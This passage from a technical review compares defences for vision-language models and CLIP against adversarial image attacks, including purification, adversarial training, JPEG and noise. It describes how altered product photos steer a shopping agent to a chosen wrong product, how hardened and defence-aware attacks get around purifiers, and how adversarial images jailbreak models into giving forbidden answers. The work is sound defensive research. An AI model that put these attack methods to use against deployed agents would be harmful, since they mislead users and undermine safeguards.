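| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 10.0–50.0% |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% | 0.0–25.0% |

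DC scores 30 points lower when the attacker knows about the defence. DiffCAP's fall from 25% to 10% is a difference of only three pages out of 20, so the size of that drop is very uncertain. DiffCAP already did badly against the attacker who did not know about it, probably because it adds too little noise to hide a change of 64 levels. Guessing among the five products would score 20%, but an agent can do worse when an attack steers it towards a particular wrong product.

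Adding more noise to most of the page appears to help considerably, raising DC's accuracy under the defence-aware attack by 23.3 points while lowering its clean accuracy by a further 2.3 points. Some of this gain may be real protection, but extra noise also makes the attacker's gradients less reliable, and testing with a single attack cannot separate the two effects.

The DiffCAP and agent tests differ in almost every respect, so their results do not measure the same thing.

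| | DiffCAP's own test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| VLM | LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| Attacker's aim | Any wrong caption or answer | One particular wrong product |
| Largest change per value | 8/255 | 64/255 |
| Area the attacker can change | Whole picture | One product photo, about 6% of the page |
| Gradient | Treats the purifier as leaving the image unchanged | Passes through the denoising network |
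| Sample | 100 pictures per dataset | 60 or 20 pages |

The agent attack has a budget eight times as large, but it can change only a small part of the page and has to make the agent choose one specific option. No study has run both attacks on the same purifier and VLM, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the budget and how much from the better gradients.

### Why these figures are upper bounds

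Like any robust accuracy, these figures are upper bounds, because a better attack could lower them. Lin and colleagues give this caution about their own diffusion purifier results because their attack has to compute gradients through the denoiser on every tile it alters and through fresh noise at every step. The attack ran for 60 steps and averaged over two purifications per step, far fewer than the 200 steps and 20 purifications in the ADBM evaluation. The 95% intervals account only for chance in the choice of pages, so a stronger attack could reduce DC's accuracy to below its interval of 45.0% to 70.0%.

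Lin and colleagues recommend that developers of new purifiers report two checks on an attack. The first runs the attack for longer to see whether accuracy keeps falling. The second increases the budget to see whether accuracy rises, as it did for undefended CLIP on food pictures in the TIMA test. If accuracy keeps falling in the first check or rises in the second, the attack is not the strongest possible, but passing both checks does not prove that it is.

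### Attacking images that the model already gets wrong

An evaluation can also overstate robustness by attacking images that CLIP already misclassifies. Suppose CLIP mistakes a photograph of a beagle for a basset hound. The attack uses the correct label to move the image's embedding further from "beagle". A defence that estimates this movement and reverses it may overshoot, bringing the embedding close enough to "beagle" for CLIP to classify the image correctly. The evaluation counts this as robustness, but the correction depends on information about the label that the attack accidentally supplied.

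*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by attacking only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly and passing the others to the defence unaltered. The paper's own defence corrects CLIP's embeddings without a diffusion model. On the 12 datasets in its main test, CLIP misclassifies about 33.5% of unaltered images. If a defence classified a fifth of those correctly only because they had been attacked, its robust accuracy would rise by 6.7 points with no gain in security.

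Some signs of this problem remain under the protocol. AOM, an earlier defence that moves every embedding whether or not the image has been attacked, averages 51.9% accuracy on clean images but 61.1% under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, so an attacker could lower accuracy more by submitting the original images. Malik and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the defence, so the attack cannot adapt to the way AOM reverses it. A stricter evaluation would count an image as robust only if the defended model classified both the original and the attacked version correctly, so robust accuracy could not exceed clean accuracy.

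## The two defences compared: unfamiliar attacks, cheaper alternatives and combinations

Purification beats adversarial fine-tuning by a wide margin in the most direct comparison of the two. Fu and colleagues tested both on the same models and pictures, with attacks at 4/255. The last column gives CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, and the others give LLaVA's results. JPEG-DL is a trainable version of JPEG compression. Both fine-tuned encoders were trained at 4/255.

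| Defence | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | General questions | Text in pictures | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 35.3 | 19.5 | 31.7% | 9.3% | 60.9% |
| FARE | 40.9 | 22.8 | 30.5% | 10.9% | 64.1% |
| JPEG-DL | 77.2 | 47.9 | 45.8% | 21.1% | 33.4% |
| DiffPure | 105.0 | 63.2 | 66.0% | 22.2% | 83.1% |
| DiffCAP | 116.9 | 72.1 | 68.5% | 28.9% | 80.9% |

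These results do not settle which defence is better, because the attackers had full access to the fine-tuned encoders but did not know about the purifiers. The JPEG row suggests that this difference matters a lot, since JPEG compression gives LLaVA nearly twice FARE's caption score but offers very little protection once an attacker takes it into account. Ranking it above adversarial training therefore mostly reflects the attacker's ignorance of the defence.

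Two further tests would make the comparison fairer. The first would compute the attack on the original LLaVA and then give the altered pictures to LLaVA with FARE, so that the attacker knew neither defence. The second would compute the attack through each defence, with accurate gradients for the purifier. Fu and colleagues attacked DiffCAP with some knowledge of the defence, but their gradients were too crude for the second test.

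The comparison also leaves out adversarially pretrained encoders, which are much stronger than FARE. In tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, LLaVA with Delta-CLIP scored 100.1 on COCO at 4/255 against an attacker with full access to the model, close to DiffPure's 105.0 against an attacker who did not know about the purification. The attacks differ somewhat, since FARE scored 52.8 in Wang and colleagues' test and 40.9 in this comparison. Even so, most of purification's apparent lead over adversarial training could come from the choice of encoder and the attacker not knowing about the defence.

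### Adversarial training against unfamiliar attacks

Adversarial training uses one kind of attack at one budget, so the model may resist nothing else. Its resistance to larger budgets depends heavily on how the encoder was trained. Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA with the attack budget doubled from 4/255, FARE's training budget, to 8/255. Under the weaker of their two attacks, the average caption score fell from 55.0 to 39.0 with FARE and from 81.5 to 64.1 with an adversarially pretrained encoder of the same size. Targeted attacks at 8/255 largely succeeded against FARE but not against the pretrained encoder.

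The losses are much steeper in the evaluation of ReACT-CLIP, a defence that corrects CLIP's embeddings. Malik and colleagues measured average accuracy over 12 datasets. With FARE it was 22.8% at 1/255, 0.9% at 4/255 and 0.1% at 8/255, and with TeCoA it was 26.4%, 4.7% and 0.4%. By contrast, Schlarmann and colleagues' larger FARE encoder, trained at 4/255, averaged 32.4% at that budget on a similar set of datasets. The encoders in the ReACT-CLIP test were small and probably trained at a lower budget, so their results are better evidence about low-compute fine-tuning than about adversarial training in general.

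Changing the type of attack seems to matter less than changing its size. Malik and colleagues tested their adversarially trained LLaVA with C&W, an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that uses a different loss from standard PGD, and with a variant that makes smoother changes. The results were consistent with those under Auto-PGD. However, the measure averages scores on clean and attacked pictures, which would partly hide a difference between attacks. AdvXL also kept much of its robustness against attacks that limit the sum of squared changes, a limit its training did not use.

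Robustness also carries over to attacks with a different aim. A jailbreak attack alters an image so that a VLM complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Malik and colleagues found that their adversarially trained models produced substantially less toxic text under such attacks, even though the training included no jailbreaks and the attacker had full access to the models.

### Purification against larger and visible changes

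Purification still works well against attacks with larger budgets, as long as its noise is strong enough to hide the attack. At 16/255, four times the budget in the main comparison, LLaVA scores 109.7 on COCO with DiffCAP and 100.0 with DiffPure, while its score with JPEG-DL falls to 5.0. In this test, DiffCAP used the higher minimum noise level that Fu and colleagues set for large attacks.

DiffCAP also worked against two attacks with other aims, again without the attacker knowing about it:

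- **Forced sentences.** DiffCAP lowered the similarity between MiniGPT-4's answers and the attacker's chosen sentences from 0.73 to 0.47, close to the level without an attack. A stronger version of the attack, which also sends queries to the model, reached 0.76 without a defence and 0.44 with DiffCAP.
- **Jailbreaks.** MiniGPT-4 gave a forbidden answer to 16 of 40 harmful requests with an ordinary picture, 24 with an attacked one and 14 with an attacked picture that DiffCAP had purified.

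Results are harder to interpret for attacks limited by something other than the largest change per pixel value. Fu and colleagues report that attacks with an L2 norm of 8/255 reduce OpenFlamingo's TextVQA accuracy from 23.8% to 4.8%, and that DiffCAP raises it to 16.2%. Taken literally, that limit allows a change of eight levels to a single pixel value, or about 0.02 levels to every value. That is a surprisingly small change to do so much damage, so the paper may scale the norm differently.

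Visible changes are a harder test. Lin and colleagues let the attacker change one product photograph on a shopping page by up to 64/255. Some attacks use low frequencies, so the change varies gradually across the photograph, like a stain or a shadow. Others are "hardened", meaning the attacker optimises them to survive random JPEG compression, resizing, noise and blur. Together, the attacks hit their target on 43 of 60 pages when the agent had no defence, so its accuracy was at most 28%. Accuracy was 30.0% with DiffCAP, which is hardly any protection, and 87.5% with four-step Divide-and-Conquer (DC), which adds far more noise.

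Lin and colleagues compared SSNI, which estimates its noise levels from the page, with a fixed noise level of t = 0.175. Both gave 90.5% accuracy on clean pages, but under attack the fixed level kept 75.0% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for SSNI. The fixed level was also ahead by 17.9 points on 273 separate pages, so its advantage is unlikely to be an accident of the first sample.

SSNI fails because its estimate barely responds to the attack. Low-frequency attacks raised the average estimated level by about 1%, from 0.0785 to 0.0793, on the part of the page with the altered photograph. The estimator treats a gradual change in colour as ordinary picture content.

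DC's mask, which gives part of the page extra noise, also contributed little. Accuracy under attack was 84.2% without the mask, and the difference from the result with it was well within the margin of error. Accuracy depended mainly on the amount of noise over the whole page. With a fixed noise level everywhere, raising t from 0.1 to 0.2 increased accuracy under attack from 51.7% to 85.0% and lowered clean accuracy by three points. Raising t from 0.3 to 0.4 lowered both.

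This appears to contradict Fu and colleagues, who found that DiffCAP's adaptive stopping rule beat fixed noise levels on COCO. Differences between the attacks explain much of the discrepancy. The rule suits faint attacks, which a little noise disrupts. But a strong, gradual change can leave the embedding stable and wrong, and the rule then stops adding noise before the attack is hidden. An operator who expects both kinds of attack would need a higher minimum noise level, which would reduce accuracy on clean pictures somewhat.

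### JPEG compression

JPEG takes a tiny fraction of the time that a diffusion model needs. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of fixed patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step Q. If rounding the original strength moves it by r, a change d made by the attacker disappears whenever

$$|d|<\frac{Q}{2}-|r|$$

For example, with Q = 16, JPEG rounds a strength of 35 to 32, so r is 3. An attack that adds 4 has no effect, because JPEG also rounds 39 to 32. An attack that adds 6 gives 41, which JPEG rounds to 48, so the compression turns a change of 6 into one of 16. An attacker who knows roughly which steps the defence uses can favour changes that cross the rounding boundary.

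Lin and colleagues calculated what share of the pattern strengths JPEG would restore by rounding and compared that share with accuracy under attack. The correlation was positive but weak, 0.19 on TextVQA and 0.26 on the shopping pages, so rounding explains only part of JPEG's effect.

For a fair comparison with purification, JPEG was set to reduce clean accuracy by no more than the purifier did. DC and JPEG at quality 60 both reduced accuracy on the clean shopping pages by 3.0 points. Under attack, the agent's accuracy was 87.5% with DC and 40.0% with JPEG. On separate pages, it was 83.2% and 44.0%. Heavier JPEG compression, at quality 10, raised accuracy under attack to 68.3% but reduced it by 7.5 points on clean pages. The gap was also large on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where accuracy against the hardened attacks was 78.3% with DC and 28.3% with the best low-compute method that had a similar effect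 on clean accuracy.

JPEG does better against faint attacks, though its results depend on what the attacker prepared for. Lin and colleagues attacked 126 TextVQA pictures at 8/255, all of which the undefended model could answer questions about. JPEG at quality 20 kept 66.9% accuracy against attacks prepared for qualities of 60 to 95, and 57.1% when the researchers added an attack prepared for qualities down to 10. Against this larger set of attacks, DC kept 87.6%, SSNI 84.7% and DiffCAP 60.6%, so heavy JPEG compression came within 3.5 percentage points of DiffCAP, one of the diffusion purifiers.

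Earlier evaluations of agents may therefore have overstated JPEG's effectiveness as a defence. Against an earlier attack at 8/255 that was not hardened in this way, JPEG and blur kept at least 95% accuracy on the same shopping pages. Against the hardened attacks at 64/255, they kept about 30%. The second budget is eight times as large, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to hardening.

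Attackers who know that the defence uses JPEG compression remove most of its remaining protection. When they optimised their attacks through the compression, accuracy at quality 60 fell from 40.0% to 8.3%, while accuracy with DC fell from 87.5% to 57.5%.

### Random noise without a diffusion model

The simplest alternative to diffusion purification is to add noise to the image without removing it afterwards. Malik and colleagues did this with LLaVA and its original CLIP encoder, and found that scores under attack rose from near zero to levels comparable with those of adversarially trained models. Scores on clean images changed little.

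Their measurements suggest that this works because noise disrupts the attack more than the picture's content. The features that LLaVA's language model receives from an attacked picture had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to those from the clean picture. Adding noise to the attacked picture raised this to 0.71. Adding noise to clean pictures changed their features much less.

The improvement held against an attacker who knew that the defence used noise and who averaged over many noisy copies while computing the attack. Malik and colleagues nevertheless say that it does not extend to attackers who are fully aware of the defence, and they recommend noise only where the attacker does not know exactly how the system processes pictures. Testing a defence against this kind of averaging is therefore useful, but passing the test does not show that the defence is secure against those with complete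 knowledge of it.

On the shopping pages, noise alone, with a standard deviation of 32 brightness levels, lowered clean accuracy by 6.5 points and kept 48.3% accuracy under attack. Purification at t = 0.2 adds nearly three times as much noise, about 92 levels, but lowered clean accuracy by only 4.0 points and kept 85.0% accuracy under attack. Because the diffusion model then removes noise, the defence can add enough to hide a strong attack without making the page unreadable. Noise alone at 16 levels kept 39.6% accuracy against attackers who did not know about it and 12.1% against those who did, much like JPEG.

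### Counterattacks and corrected embeddings

Some defences for CLIP respond to an attack with another small change to the picture. These counterattacks run an optimisation on each incoming picture to reverse the shift the attacker caused in its embedding. TTC was the first of these methods to test for an attack before responding, which it does by adding weak noise and measuring how far the embedding moves. MAC guides the counterattack with several altered views of the picture.

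ReACT-CLIP corrects the embedding directly. It adds two amounts of noise, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.05 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and measures how far each moves the embedding. From these distances it computes a relative increase r and a new noise strength σ:

$$r=\frac{d_{\text{high}}-d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}},\qquad \sigma=0.03+0.042\,r$$

It then averages the embeddings of ten copies of the picture, each with added noise of strength σ. If u is the original embedding and a is this average, the corrected embedding is u + 2(a − u). This moves the embedding twice as far as averaging alone would, because noise usually undoes only part of the attack. The embedding stays unchanged if a separate test suggests that the picture does not appear to be attacked.

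The table gives average accuracy on 12 datasets under ten steps of PGD. The attacks on FARE appear to use its own weights, because they succeed so completely, while the attacks on the other defences use only the original CLIP.

| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 54.4% | 22.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
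| TTC | 62.6% | 32.4% | 23.3% | 9.7% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| MAC | 66.1% | 23.7% | 33.3% | 19.0% | 8.8% | 0.9% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 59.9% | 59.8% | 58.9% |

Counterattacks reduce clean accuracy only slightly, but they fail as the attack budget grows, even though the attacker does not know about them. ReACT-CLIP's accuracy hardly changes with the budget. It also stays between 56% and 61% under C&W and AutoAttack on nine of the datasets, at budgets up to 16/255.

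That stability does not show that the defence would withstand a determined attacker. As in the TIMA test, the larger attacks do slightly less damage than those at 1/255, so they cannot be the strongest possible. Larger attacks on the original CLIP also make the embedding react more strongly to noise, which helps ReACT-CLIP detect them and choose a larger correction. An attacker who knew the rule could look for a picture that CLIP gets wrong but whose embedding reacts to noise like that of a clean picture. The ReACT-CLIP evaluation does not test any of the defences against such an attack.

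ReACT-CLIP probably would not protect LLaVA either, because, like CLIPure, it corrects only CLIP's summary vector.

### Do combined defences add up?

An adversarially trained encoder and a purifier act at different points, so a developer could use both. None of the comparisons by Fu, Lin or Malik and their colleagues measures this combination in a VLM. The closest result comes from adding random noise to the pictures given to LLaVA with an adversarially trained encoder. Malik and colleagues describe the gains as only complementary, whereas the gains with the original encoder were large. With the adversarially trained encoder, features from attacked pictures already had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to those from clean pictures. This left little for the noise to correct, and adding it barely changed the similarity.

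By the same reasoning, a purifier would probably add less protection to a robust encoder than to an ordinary one, while the losses in accuracy on clean images could accumulate. FARE and DiffCAP each reduce LLaVA's accuracy at reading text by about a quarter. If each caused the same proportional loss when the two were combined, accuracy would fall from 37.1% to about 21%. A robust encoder might allow the purifier to use less noise, which would reduce that loss, but this would need to be tested.

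Changing the text prompt is another addition that takes little compute. Malik and colleagues tried telling LLaVA that the picture might have been, or certainly had been, attacked, and also tried adding random words to the question. These changes brought only marginal gains with the original encoder under the stronger attack, and helped somewhat more with robust encoders.

On the shopping pages, combining simple image processing with purification did protect better than either alone. Many websites shrink and recompress the pictures that people upload. Lin and colleagues imitated this by halving the width and height of each attacked photograph, saving it as a JPEG at quality 75 and enlarging it again. This processing alone reduced the low-frequency attacks' successes from 41 of 60 pages to 2. The hardened attacks still succeeded on 31 pages, so the undefended agent's accuracy was at most 48%.

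| Purifier | Hardened attack | After web processing |
|---|---|---|
| DiffCAP | 31.7% | 60.0% |
| SSNI | 56.7% | 88.3% |
| DC, 4 steps | 85.0% | 90.8% |

SSNI combined with the web processing does far better than either alone, because the processing weakens the attack enough for SSNI's modest noise to remove the rest. DC gains less because it already removes most of the attack by itself. But these attackers did not know about the purifiers, and an attack computed through both the web processing and the purifier might remove much of the gain. Lin and colleagues do not report how much the extra processing harms performance on clean pages.

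### The defences side by side

The table gives the main results for each defence. The first three rows cover LLaVA, with attacked scores for COCO captions. The next three cover the shopping agent at 64/255, and the last covers CLIP's average over 12 datasets. Figures are not comparable between these groups, and all the attacked results are upper bounds. The compute figures for the first two rows are rough estimates.

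| Defence | Data needed | Extra compute | Clean cost | Defence-unaware attacker | Defence-aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 1.28 million ImageNet pictures | 31–156 GPU-hours once | 9.5 points on TextVQA | No separate test | 40.9 at 4/255 |
| Delta-CLIP | About 1.3 billion captioned web images | 43,000 chip-hours once | 1.0 point on TextVQA, against OpenAI's CLIP | No separate test | 100.1 at 4/255 |
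| DiffCAP | Ready-made diffusion model, 100 pairs of pictures | 1.1 seconds per picture | 8.8 points on TextVQA | 116.9 at 4/255 | 114.9 at 8/255, with approximate gradients |
| DC, 4 steps, tiles | Ready-made diffusion model | 4.2 seconds per decision | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | None | Negligible | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise, 16 levels | None | Negligible | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
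| ReACT-CLIP | Attacked pictures from one dataset, for calibration | 3 to 13 extra encoder passes per picture | 1.1 points | 61.0% at 4/255 | Not tested |
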